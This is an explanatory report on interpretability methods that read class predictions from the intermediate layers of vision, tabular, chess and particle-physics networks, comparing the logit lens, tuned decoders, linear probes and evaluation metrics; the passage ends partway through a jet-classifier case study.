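# Reading predictions from the intermediate layers of vision, tabular and other non-language neural networks

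## Classifiers, hidden layers and the idea of an early prediction

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. The input passes through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and only the last part of the network turns a list into class scores. The lists in between have no agreed meaning, but researchers can convert them into class scores too, to find out what answer the network would give if the computation stopped early. The technique is best known from language models, but researchers have also applied it to networks that handle images, tables, particle collisions and chess positions.

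### From a hidden state to class probabilities

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network holds for an input, or for one part of it, after a given layer. The head is the final part of the network, which turns the last hidden state into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. In the simplest head, each class has its own list of weights, as long as the hidden state, and the class's logit is found by multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

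Take a toy network with three classes and hidden states of only three numbers. For some photograph, the last hidden state is (2, 1, −1). The logit for "cat" is then 1×2 + 0×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 3, and the whole pass looks like this:

| Class | Weights in the head | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, −1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.72 |
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.27 |
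| ship | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

This arithmetic doesn't depend on which layer the vector came from, so applying it to the hidden state of an earlier layer gives an early prediction. If the hidden state one layer earlier was (1, 1, 0), the same weights give logits of 1, 2 and 0, and "dog" has the highest probability, 0.67.

An early reading through the head may not mean anything. Suppose the earlier layer held the right three numbers in the wrong order, as (−1, 2, 1), and the last layer only reordered them. The earlier layer would contain all the information needed for "cat", but the head would return "ship" with a probability of 0.73. Such a reading therefore makes sense only if earlier layers encode class information in the directions that the head's weights pick out, and one needs some reason to expect that they do.

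### The residual stream

Much of the reason lies in how modern networks are built. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had run into a practical problem: deeper networks were harder to train. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their plain 34-layer network made more errors than their plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). Their remedy was to let each small group of layers, or block, compute only a correction F(x) to its input x, and to pass on the sum:

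$$y = x + F(x)$$

With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer version. The learned corrections were generally small.

A network of this kind carries one running vector from the first block to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original encoding of the input and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

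In the toy network, the last layer adds (1, 0, −1) to the earlier state (1, 1, 0). Because the head only multiplies and sums, the logits add up in the same way. The update contributes 2 to "cat", 0 to "dog" and −1 to "ship", which moves the logits from (1, 2, 0) to (3, 2, −1). An early reading is therefore a partial sum of the final logits. If the remaining updates are small, the partial sum must be close to the total. Reordering the whole vector, as in the "ship" example, would take a large update that replaced the old numbers with new ones.

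Such an update remains possible, so the argument describes a tendency. It is also exact only for a linear head, but many networks rescale the stream before the head, and some heads contain a further non-linear layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that convolutional residual networks apply non-linear functions to the stream itself, so the argument fits these networks less well than it fits transformers.

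### The iterative inference hypothesis

The idea that a deep network refines an answer step by step arose from the puzzling finding that removing a layer from a residual network raises its error only a little. On the usual view of deep learning, each layer computes new and more abstract features from those of the layer before, so removing one should ruin everything downstream. This happened in an older 15-layer network without shortcuts, whose error on a ten-class image set rose to about 90%, which is chance. One group also shuffled layers inside a trained 110-layer residual network and found that many of the new orders raised the error only slightly.

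Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed an explanation. Residual networks for images consist of stages, groups of blocks whose hidden states have the same size. The first block of a stage gives a rough estimate of the stage's features, and the later blocks improve the estimate without changing what each feature stands for. Written out, if $a_i^k$ is the value of feature i after block k and $A_i$ is the value towards which that feature converges, then the expected difference between them, over many inputs, is zero:

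$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. In the first three of its four stages, the average difference was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage underestimated its final values. Only that stage produces hidden states of the size the head accepts, so the evidence is weakest where an early reading through the head is possible.

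Greff and colleagues wrote about features in general. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tied the refinement to the prediction. Let $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ be the loss, the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer, that results from applying the classifier directly to the hidden state $h_i$. For small updates, the loss at the end of the network is approximately

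$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Each term in the sum compares a block's update with the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A negative term means the block moved the hidden state towards a better answer. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it pushes the terms on the right to be negative.

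Measurements by Jastrzębski and colleagues on small image sets partly agreed with this. The updates pointed against the gradient in all blocks, most strongly in the higher ones. But in two of the four architectures, the first few updates were up to twice as long as the vectors they modified, and removing the first block sharply reduced accuracy. They concluded that low blocks mostly build a representation and high blocks refine it.

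They also applied the network's classifier after each block of the last stage and found that accuracy rose very gradually from one block to the next. They were reading intermediate predictions about three years before the technique got its present name. The method worked only in the last stage of each multi-stage network, because hidden states from earlier stages do not fit the classifier. In their 110-layer network, it covered 18 of the 54 blocks.

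In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) describe the current form of the idea, which is that the residual stream refines representations iteratively instead of learning entirely new ones. They treat it as compatible with the circuit hypothesis, which holds that individual components have specialised functions along distinct pathways.

If the hypothesis holds for a network, accuracy should rise and loss should fall, on average, over its later layers, and removing one late layer should do little harm. Most inputs should keep their predicted class from one late block to the next, and the changes should occur mostly in borderline cases. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the next block corrected a good share of the borderline cases, those in which a shift of less than 10% in probability would change the predicted class.

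The hypothesis does not specify how deep in the network refinement begins. It describes average behavior, so a block may lower the loss over a whole dataset while making a few correct answers wrong. It also does not guarantee that the probabilities at an early layer are reliable, or that the final head can decode a state from the phase when the network is still building its representation. Refining layers are also not identical to one another. When Jastrzębski and colleagues forced the upper blocks of each stage to share the same weights, the network performed worse.

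### Three kinds of network

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Its hidden state is a grid of positions, each with a set of numbers called channels. In the 50-layer network of He and colleagues, the grid shrinks from 56×56 positions with 256 channels after the first stage of residual blocks to 7×7 positions with 2,048 channels after the last. The network then averages over the grid and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers to a head with 1,000 outputs, so a 256-channel vector from the first stage does not fit that head.

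Vision transformers avoid this obstacle. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector, or token. They added a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The network learns its starting value in training. In every layer, an operation called attention lets the tokens exchange information. The head takes only the class token's final state, but hidden states have the same length in every layer, so it can take a token from any layer. That length is 768 numbers in the smallest version, which has 12 layers, and 1,280 in the largest, which has 32. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, regard the head's list of weights for a class as a prototype of that class, and the logit as a measure of how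 well a token matches it.

Tabular foundation models work on tables of data, such as patient records with a column for the diagnosis. An ordinary classifier learns one task from its training data, whereas a tabular foundation model receives a new task as its input, made up of support rows with given labels and query rows whose labels it has to predict. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained one such model, a transformer called TabPFN (version 2), on around 100 million synthetic tables. It handles an unfamiliar real table in a single pass, without changing its weights. The six models that Balef and colleagues examined have 12 or 24 main layers, and their heads have ten outputs, for up to ten classes. An early prediction has to be read from the query rows, because the hidden states of the support rows contain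 label information from the start.

The design has since changed in ways that affect such readings. TabPFN's second version kept a separate vector for each cell of the table. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developer's technical report on a later version, describes a network with one vector per row and a different kind of head. This head compares the final state of a query row with those of all the support rows and averages the support rows' labels, giving more weight to closer matches. Classes no longer have fixed output positions, and there can be up to 160 of them. An early reading through such a head would presumably also need the support rows' states from the same early layer. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) keeps this overall design in a model that ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular prediction. The rival model TabFM also uses one vector per row, and according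 to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), both TabFM and TabPFN-3 process these vectors in 24 transformer blocks.

### The logit lens, and what changes outside language

The name "logit lens" comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post examined GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,257. Nostalgebraist applied the model's own output step to the hidden states of intermediate layers and found that the resulting guesses often made sense and gradually converged on the final one. The post also gave reasons why this should work, even though a network could in principle rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing information. Residual connections make it easy to leave the vector's coordinates unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small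 changes over a few big ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, still counts the reliance on a shared format among the method's main limitations, because intermediate representations may be organised very differently from those the output layer normally receives.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how to apply the lens to a vision transformer by replacing the projection onto the vocabulary with the classifier head, applied to the class token. No other change is needed, but the results need a different interpretation.

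Classifiers have far fewer possible answers than language models. A random guess is right about once in 50,000 times over GPT-2's vocabulary, once in 1,000 over ImageNet's classes and half the time on a medical table with two classes, so the same early accuracy can be well above chance in one network and no better than chance in another. Wrong guesses also carry less information. For the word after "GPT-3, an", GPT-2's early layers gave candidates such as "enormous", which fits the sentence although the text continued differently. A wrong answer on a two-class table can only be the other class. Vilas and colleagues therefore expect the method to show how a vision transformer builds up categories, whereas in language it shows how a model anticipates words.

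A sentence usually has several acceptable continuations, and *interpreting GPT* compared early guesses with the model's final choice rather than with the true next token. A test photograph or a held-out table row, by contrast, comes with a label, so researchers can check at every layer whether the prediction is correct as well as whether it matches the final output. An early layer may predict the correct label even when the final output is wrong.

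A classifier's input and output also belong to different spaces. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, so applying the lens before the first layer roughly returns the input word. In a vision transformer, as Vilas and colleagues stress, the matrix that encodes patches is unrelated to the one that scores classes. The class token also starts out identical for every image, so reading it before the first layer gives the same class scores for a cat and a ship. Any difference between the two predictions at a later layer must come from the layers up to that point.

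## Three ways to turn a hidden state into a class prediction

Getting a prediction from an intermediate layer requires a function that turns the layer's hidden state into class scores. The common choices are the network's own head, a copy of the head retrained for that layer, and a new linear classifier. Their predictions can differ sharply. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider. At one layer, the network's own head did far worse than chance, while a new linear classifier nearly matched the full network.

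### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final head, unchanged, to the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer ℓ. For a transformer with a linear head, this gives

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell) + b\big)$$

Here W holds one row of weights per class, b adds a constant to each class's logit, and Norm is the rescaling step just before the head. All three come from the network's original training, so the method needs no training data, and it uses labels only to check its predictions. It requires one ordinary pass through the network plus one application of the head per layer.

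A high score means that the head could pick out the right class if the later layers added nothing. A low score is harder to interpret, and it is meaningless unless the hidden state is the kind of vector the head can take.

For a start, the hidden state must have as many entries as each row of W. It must also go through the final normalisation. Layer normalisation, the usual kind in transformers, subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

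$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The toy network in the previous section had no such step, so the length of its hidden state affected its class probabilities. The hidden state (1, 1, 0) gave "dog" a probability of 0.67. Doubling it to (2, 2, 0) leaves its direction unchanged but raises the probability to 0.87. The residual stream is a running sum, so its length varies with depth. Without normalisation, an apparent rise in confidence might reflect only a longer vector. The gains also scale some entries more than others, which can change which class has the highest probability.

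The last requirement is to choose the right vector. In a standard vision transformer this is the class token, but the classifier built on DINOv2, a widely used image model, takes the class token concatenated with the average of the patch tokens, so a reading from an earlier layer has to combine them the same way. The chess network examined in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses the vectors of all 64 squares at once. In the jet classifier, Rai and Ganguly had to average the particles' vectors in the earlier layers, although the head had learned to read the output of later blocks that combine the particles differently.

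Many researchers also put single patch tokens through the head to map where in an image the network detects a class. These vectors have the right length, but a standard head never receives them in training. To check whether such maps make sense, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, averaged the true class's logit separately over each image's object patches and background patches. In a standard model (ViT-B/16), the object patches scored higher in 98.4% of images. In a model of the same design trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a different optimisation method, the object patches scored higher in only 6.4% of images, so the maps were nearly always inverted. All the models were accurate, so poor classification doesn't explain the inversion.

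Schaffer and colleagues also proved that infinitely many weight settings let a toy one-layer transformer implement the best possible rule for a simple task. Some of these settings give the object higher scores than the background, and others do the reverse. Training a network to get the final answer right therefore doesn't determine what its head will output for a vector it never received in training.

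### Why most convolutional networks need a new classifier

Convolutional networks usually don't meet the first requirement, because the number of channels changes from stage to stage. In the 110-layer network of Jastrzębski and colleagues, the head takes 64 numbers as input, one per channel of the last stage, but averaging over the grid in the first stage gives only 16.

Filling the gap with zeros would make the arithmetic possible, but the result would be meaningless because a learned convolution mixes the old channels into new ones between stages. The fifth channel of the first stage therefore has no particular connection with the fifth channel of the last. The practical solution is to average over the grid and train a new classifier on the resulting 16 numbers. For ten classes, this classifier needs only 160 weights and ten constants. However, averaging discards the position of every feature,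 so a low score in an early stage may partly reflect this loss.

The obstacle is the changing number of channels, not convolution itself. Jastrzębski and colleagues also built a network with 100 channels and a 32×32 grid throughout, so its classifier can be applied after any of its ten blocks. The classifier may still be imperfectly suited to the earlier blocks, because it begins with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages computed from the last block's output during training.

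### Pre-norm and post-norm transformers

In transformers the width stays constant, but the placement of the normalisation decides whether the simple formula above is the right one. Each layer has two parts, an attention step A and a small feed-forward network M that processes each token separately. A pre-norm transformer normalises only the input to each part:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + M_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_\ell))$$

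The residual stream itself stays a plain sum. If $F_j$ stands for everything that layer j adds to it, the final logits of a network with L layers are

$$W\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} F_j\Big) + b$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that setting the sum to zero leaves exactly the logit lens. So applying the logit lens at layer ℓ of a pre-norm network is the same as running the network to the end with the outputs of all later layers replaced by zeros.

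A post-norm transformer, by contrast, normalises the stream itself after every addition:

$$h'_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1} + A_\ell(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}(h'_\ell + M_\ell(h'_\ell))$$

A hidden state from an early layer has therefore missed many rescalings that it would have gone through on its way to the head. The chess network, the policy network of the engine Leela Chess Zero, is of this type. It gives a probability to each legal move, so moves play the part of classes. To read it, Sandmann and colleagues went back to the idea of replacing later outputs with zeros. They run the network normally up to layer k. In every layer after that, they set the outputs of A and M to zero but keep both normalisations, so that the state goes through the step

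$$h \leftarrow \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

twice per remaining layer, each time with that layer's own gains. They compute μ and σ afresh from the truncated state, and finally apply the head unchanged.

These steps are kept because of their gains. Leela has 15 layers, so a state taken after the fifth still goes through 20 normalisations. If one entry had a gain of 0.9 in all of them and another had a gain of 1, the first would shrink to about an eighth of its size relative to the second (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, ignoring the repeated subtraction of the mean). A reading that skipped these steps would give the first entry far too much weight.

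Sandmann and colleagues drop the biases β of the later normalisations, reasoning that these are constants added by later layers and should be removed with everything else those layers add. This is debatable, because a bias may encode a general preference for certain moves but may also help translate between the formats of different layers. The choice made little difference in practice, since keeping the biases changed the share of solved chess puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

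The same question arises for tabular models. Balef and colleagues studied six: TabICL and LimiX-16M, which are pre-norm, and LimiX-2M and three versions of TabPFN, which are post-norm. The extension is unnecessary for LimiX-2M and TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5 because their normalisations have no learned gains or biases. Each layer's output already has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so normalising it again changes nothing. The later normalisations would alter the reading only in the first version of TabPFN, which has learned gains and biases.

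### When the head is itself a small network

Tabular models depart from the formula in another way. The head of TabPFN's second version has two layers. The first turns the hidden state's 192 numbers into 768, a non-linear function is applied to each, and the second turns the results into ten logits. The head has 155,914 weights and constants.

We can still apply this head to an earlier state, but the result is no longer a linear projection. No single direction in the hidden state stands for a class, and the logits are no longer a sum of contributions from each layer. Suppose one unit inside the head subtracts 1 from its input and returns the result if positive, or zero otherwise. If an early state supplies 0.6, the unit returns zero, as it would for a later update of 0.6 on its own. Together they supply 1.2, and the unit returns 0.2. Evidence can therefore build up in the hidden state for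 several layers without affecting the logits, then change them suddenly. A jump in the lens reading of such a model doesn't prove that the layer where it occurs contributed most of the evidence.

### Correcting the reading layer by layer

The idea of fitting the reader to each layer comes from language models. Belrose and colleagues found that the plain logit lens gave poor results in several of them, for two reasons. First, the later layers' updates may not average to zero. If they always push the hidden state in some direction, the head relies on that push, and leaving it out distorts every early reading in the same way. In GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the lens systematically favoured certain words in almost every layer. Second, hidden states vary along directions that gradually change from layer to layer, so the head may misread an early state.

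Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned constant $c_\ell$ to deal with the first problem and a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to deal with the second:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)$$

In the previous section's "ship" example, the scrambled state was (−1, 2, 1). A matrix that moves the first number to the end turns it into (2, 1, −1), and the unchanged head predicts "cat" with its original probability of 0.72.

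Belrose and colleagues trained one such correction per layer and kept the model frozen. They trained each correction to match the model's own final output rather than the true next word, so that training would not reward learning anything beyond what the model had learned.

Layer-specific decoders carry the idea over to tabular models, with a different target. Each layer gets its own copy of the head, $g$, with its own weights $\theta_\ell$:

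$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g_{\theta_\ell}(h_\ell)\big), \qquad \theta_\ell = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\ell(y)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the usual training penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability, averaged over the query rows of many synthetic tables. The rest of the network stays frozen. In *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2025) trained decoders of this kind for the second version of TabPFN. They trained each decoder on about 820,000 synthetic tables of 1,152 rows with up to ten classes, and needed only a single consumer graphics card.

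Balef and colleagues extended the method to six models. For every layer, they took a copy of the model's original head and trained it further. They call the result both a "tabular logit lens" and a "tabular tuned lens", although the original logit lens involves no training, and the original tuned lens leaves the head unchanged and doesn't learn from labels. Training a full set of heads on one data-centre GPU took from 6.6 hours for LimiX-2M to 18.1 hours for the 24-layer TabPFN 2.5. For a small six-layer model that the group trained themselves, the heads took 12.9 hours to train and the model took 62.3.

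The decoders need to be trained only once, and then work on any new table that the model itself can handle. A good score shows that a head of the original design, adjusted to this layer, can extract the labels of a table it has never seen. A poor score may have more than one cause, including the tables used to train the decoders. Balef and colleagues produced all of these with the generator published for TabICL, and they acknowledge that it may not suit models that learned from richer synthetic data.

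### The linear probe

A linear probe abandons the original head altogether. It is a new linear classifier for one layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(V_\ell h_\ell + d_\ell)$$

The probe learns its weights $V_\ell$ and constants $d_\ell$ from labelled examples of the task under study. The hidden state can have any width, and its entries can be in any order. In the "ship" example, the probe could learn the weights (−1, 1, 0) for "cat", which give the state (−1, 2, 1) the correct logit of 3.

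Belrose and colleagues preferred to correct the hidden state rather than train new output weights, partly because a language model's vocabulary is so large that a new output layer has far more parameters than a correction matrix. For classifiers with few classes, the new output layer, or probe, is smaller. With a hidden state of 192 numbers and ten classes, a probe has 1,930 parameters and a tuned-lens correction has 37,056.

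The main drawback of a probe is that it needs labelled data. Rai and Ganguly fitted a probe to each layer using 7,000 jets and tested it on 3,000 others. Vilas and colleagues, who compared probes with the logit lens in a vision transformer, note that probing requires an extra pass over the training images and a separate fit for every layer and token position.

Training a probe on a tabular model also reduces the labelled data available to the model. A probe trained on the support rows would only learn to copy their labels, so Balef and colleagues removed half of each table's training rows from the support set and trained the probe on them as additional query rows. This left the model with half as many labelled rows, which makes the probe's results hard to compare directly with the model's normal performance.

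### Information present and information used

The main objection to trained readers is that they may find information the network never uses. Suppose most of the cat photographs in a dataset were taken indoors, and one number in an early hidden state records indoor lighting. If later layers cancel that number, it doesn't affect the final answer, but a probe would still use it, and the probe's accuracy would suggest that the network was already computing the answer "cat". Vilas and colleagues raise this objection. In their comparison, the probes often decoded the class more accurately than the lens but did not reliably show which parts of the image mattered to the network's decision.

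A hidden state is computed from the input (which, in a tabular model, includes the support rows), so it can't contain more information about the label than the input does. Later layers can't add information about the label, but they can make it easier for a given kind of reader to extract. A sufficiently powerful reader could classify the photograph from the raw pixels, before the network has processed them at all. A success by TabPFN's two-layer decoder is therefore weaker evidence about the hidden state than an equal success by a linear probe, because the decoder can do more of the computation itself. However, the decoder has to work on tables it has never seen, whereas the probe can be fitted to the table at hand.

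The opposite objection applies to the logit lens, which misses information stored in directions that the head doesn't use. In the jet classifier, for example, the new linear classifier found information in the hidden state that the original head could not. A low lens score also doesn't show that the network isn't using the information. In normal operation, the next layer receives the early hidden state and the head never does, and that layer may depend on exactly the directions that the head doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues add that replacing the later updates with zeros is somewhat arbitrary, because the network never ran that way in training.

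Training a reader to match the network's final output, as the tuned lens does, only partly answers the objection about unused information. Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find chess positions in which an intermediate layer has the right move and the final output does not. This training penalises the reader for every such disagreement, so it tends to hide the cases they were looking for. They used the logit lens because it has no training target.

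None of the three readers can show by itself that the network uses what the reader finds. Showing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher removes or changes the relevant direction in the hidden state and checks whether the final output changes. Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens in language models and found that the directions with the most influence on its readings also tended to have a large influence on the model's output. For tabular decoders and probes, a reading alone does not establish whether the network uses the information.

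| | Logit lens | Layer-specific decoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | the original head, unchanged | a copy of the head, retrained for one layer | a new linear classifier for one layer |
| Training data | none | synthetic tables with labels | labelled examples of the task under study |
| Cost | one pass through the network | about 7 to 18 GPU-hours per tabular model, once | a pass over the training examples and a new fit for every layer and task |
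| Hidden state must match the head's width | yes | yes | no |
| A high score means | the final head could read the class now | a head of the same design could read the class after adjustment | some linear reader could extract the class |
| A low score may also mean | the information lies in other directions | the synthetic training tables were unsuitable | there were too few labelled examples, or the information is not in linear form |
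| Main risk | missing information that later layers use | finding information that the network ignores | finding information that the network ignores |

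## What accuracy, ROC-AUC and entropy show at each layer

Any reader a researcher chooses produces class scores for every input at every layer. To compare layers, the researcher has to reduce each layer's scores to a single number, usually accuracy, ROC-AUC or entropy. These numbers measure different properties of the scores, so the same layer can look useless by one and perfect by another.

### Accuracy and class imbalance

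Accuracy is the share of inputs whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. With two classes, the prediction depends only on a single score, the logit of the "positive" class (such as patients with a disease) minus the logit of the "negative" class. The network predicts the positive class when this score is above a threshold of zero.

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If a table has 95 healthy patients for every 5 ill ones, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. With β negatives for every positive, a classifier that always predicts negative has an accuracy of β/(1+β), as *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2024) points out.

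Accuracy can be misleading at early layers, where hidden states may differ very little in the directions that the head reads. Suppose 95% of patients are negative and the head gives every patient the same score at some layer. Accuracy is 95% if that score is slightly below zero and 5% if it is slightly above. The next layer could raise accuracy from 5% to 95% just by subtracting a constant. A plot of accuracy against depth would show a sudden jump, although the score would still be the same for every patient.

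Balanced accuracy corrects for the sizes of the classes. It is the average over the K classes of the share of each class's inputs that the network predicts correctly:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correct}_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of inputs in class k. A reading that always predicts the same class gets every input in that class right and all others wrong, so it scores 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), which calls the measure macro recall, interprets it as the chance of correctly classifying a random member of a randomly chosen class.

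Balanced accuracy is noisy when a class is small. If the test set has only five ill patients, each accounts for ten percentage points of balanced accuracy, so a single changed prediction can look like progress between two layers. Balanced accuracy also depends on the classification threshold.

### Ranking inputs with ROC-AUC

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

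$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_{j \in -}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

The sums run over all pairs of one positive and one negative input, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ROC-AUC is 1 if every positive outscores every negative, and 0 if every negative outscores every positive. A constant reading produces only ties, so it gets 0.5 however unequal the classes are.

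ROC-AUC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives scoring above a threshold against the share of negatives scoring above it, as the threshold drops from above the highest score to below the lowest. The area under this curve equals the probability in the formula.

ROC-AUC is defined for two classes, so networks with more classes need an extended version. The documentation for scikit-learn's widely used *roc_auc_score* function describes two. The one-vs-rest version treats each class in turn as positive and all others as negative, then averages the results. The one-vs-one version compares two classes at a time, using only their own inputs, and averages over all pairs. Even when every class has equal weight, class sizes affect the one-vs-rest score but not the one-vs-one score, because larger classes make up more of each "rest".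 Two published ROC-AUC values for the same layer may therefore not be comparable if they use different versions.

ROC-AUC ranks inputs by their score for one class, whereas class identifiability, a measure used for vision transformers, ranks the classes for one input.

### Entropy

Prediction entropy describes how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

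Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ classes, when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is 1 bit for two classes and almost 10 bits for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so raw entropies from different tasks are not directly comparable.

In the toy network from the start of the report, the earlier hidden state gave cat, dog and ship probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, which have an entropy of 1.20 bits. At the final state, entropy fell to 0.93 bits and the prediction changed from "dog" to "cat". The entropy formula doesn't include the correct label, so a researcher can calculate entropy for unlabelled inputs, but a low value is no evidence that the prediction is right. Entropy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of correct predictions.

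*Entropy-Lens* (2025) includes a small test of vision transformers on 20 images from each of 20 ImageNet classes. In every model, entropy started high and fell mostly in the final layers. In ViT Large, which has about 300 million parameters, the fall began earlier and was smoother than in the other models, which had at most about 86 million. *Entropy-Lens* suggests that behavior changes abruptly between these sizes, but ViT Large also has 24 layers, compared with 12 in the base model, and is the only large model tested. High early entropy, like a low lens score, may also mean only that the head decodes the early states poorly.

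### Four inputs at two layers

The measures can disagree completely. Take two positive and two negative inputs, with these scores at two layers:

| Layer | Scores of the positives | Scores of the negatives | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1, 2.6 | 2.0, 1.4 | 50% | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| B | −1.2, −0.8 | 0.9, 1.5 | 0% | 0 | 0.81 bits |

At layer A, all four scores are above zero, so the network would classify every input as positive and be right half the time. But both positives score higher than both negatives, so any threshold between 2.0 and 2.6 would classify all four correctly. Chance-level accuracy therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks information about the class. Balanced accuracy is also 50%, because the classes are the same size and the problem is the threshold. Entropy doesn't reveal the problem either, since the negative input with a score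 of 2.0 has a probability of 0.88 for the wrong class.

At layer B, every prediction is wrong, and moving the threshold cannot raise accuracy above 50%. Reversing the sign of the scores makes every prediction right and raises the ROC-AUC from 0 to 1. Scores unrelated to the class would give a ROC-AUC near 0.5, so a value far below 0.5 shows that the hidden state contains class information and that the head ranks the classes in reverse order.

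With fewer inputs, the ROC-AUC must be further below 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A worthless score produces a ROC-AUC of 0 one time in six when there are only two positives and two negatives. With 10,000 inputs split evenly between the classes, it falls between about 0.49 and 0.51 in 95% of samples.

A layer can contain information about the class even when its ROC-AUC is exactly 0.5. For example, if the positives score −3 and 3 and the negatives score −1 and 1, ROC-AUC is 0.5, but the absolute values of the scores separate the classes perfectly. The hidden state may also separate the classes along a direction that doesn't affect the score.

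For two classes, the effects of simple changes to the scores are as follows:

| Change to every score | Accuracy and balanced accuracy | ROC-AUC | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the same constant | may change | stays the same | may change |
| Multiplying by the same positive number | stay the same | stays the same | changes |
| Reversing the sign | right and wrong predictions swap | becomes 1 minus the old value | stays the same |

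These rules matter because an intermediate reading can differ from the final one by a shift, a change of scale or a flipped sign. The shift can come from updates that the later layers always add, and the change of scale can come from the length of the hidden state. The sign can flip because training doesn't fix the sign of a reading that the network never uses.

With more than two classes, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can change ROC-AUC. Suppose one input has logits of (1, 0, 0) and another has (0.5, 0, −4.5). Their probabilities for the first class are 0.58 and 0.62, so the second input ranks higher. Doubling all the logits changes the probabilities to 0.79 and 0.73, so the first input now ranks higher. The predicted class for both inputs is still the first class. A layer that only scaled up every logit vector could therefore change multiclass ROC-AUC without changing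 accuracy.

### A jet classifier that ranks backwards

The jet classifier that Rai and Ganguly studied is a real case that resembles layer B. It distinguishes top-quark jets from ordinary jets, which come from light quarks and gluons. A top quark decays into three quarks, so its jet tends to have three dense cores. The study used simulated jets with up to 200 particles each.

The network is a Particle Transformer, a design introduced in *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* (2022). It represents each particle as a vector, and a stack of particle-attention layers passes information between these vectors. A class token is added after these layers and gathers information from all the particles in two class-attention blocks. The head receives only the class token.

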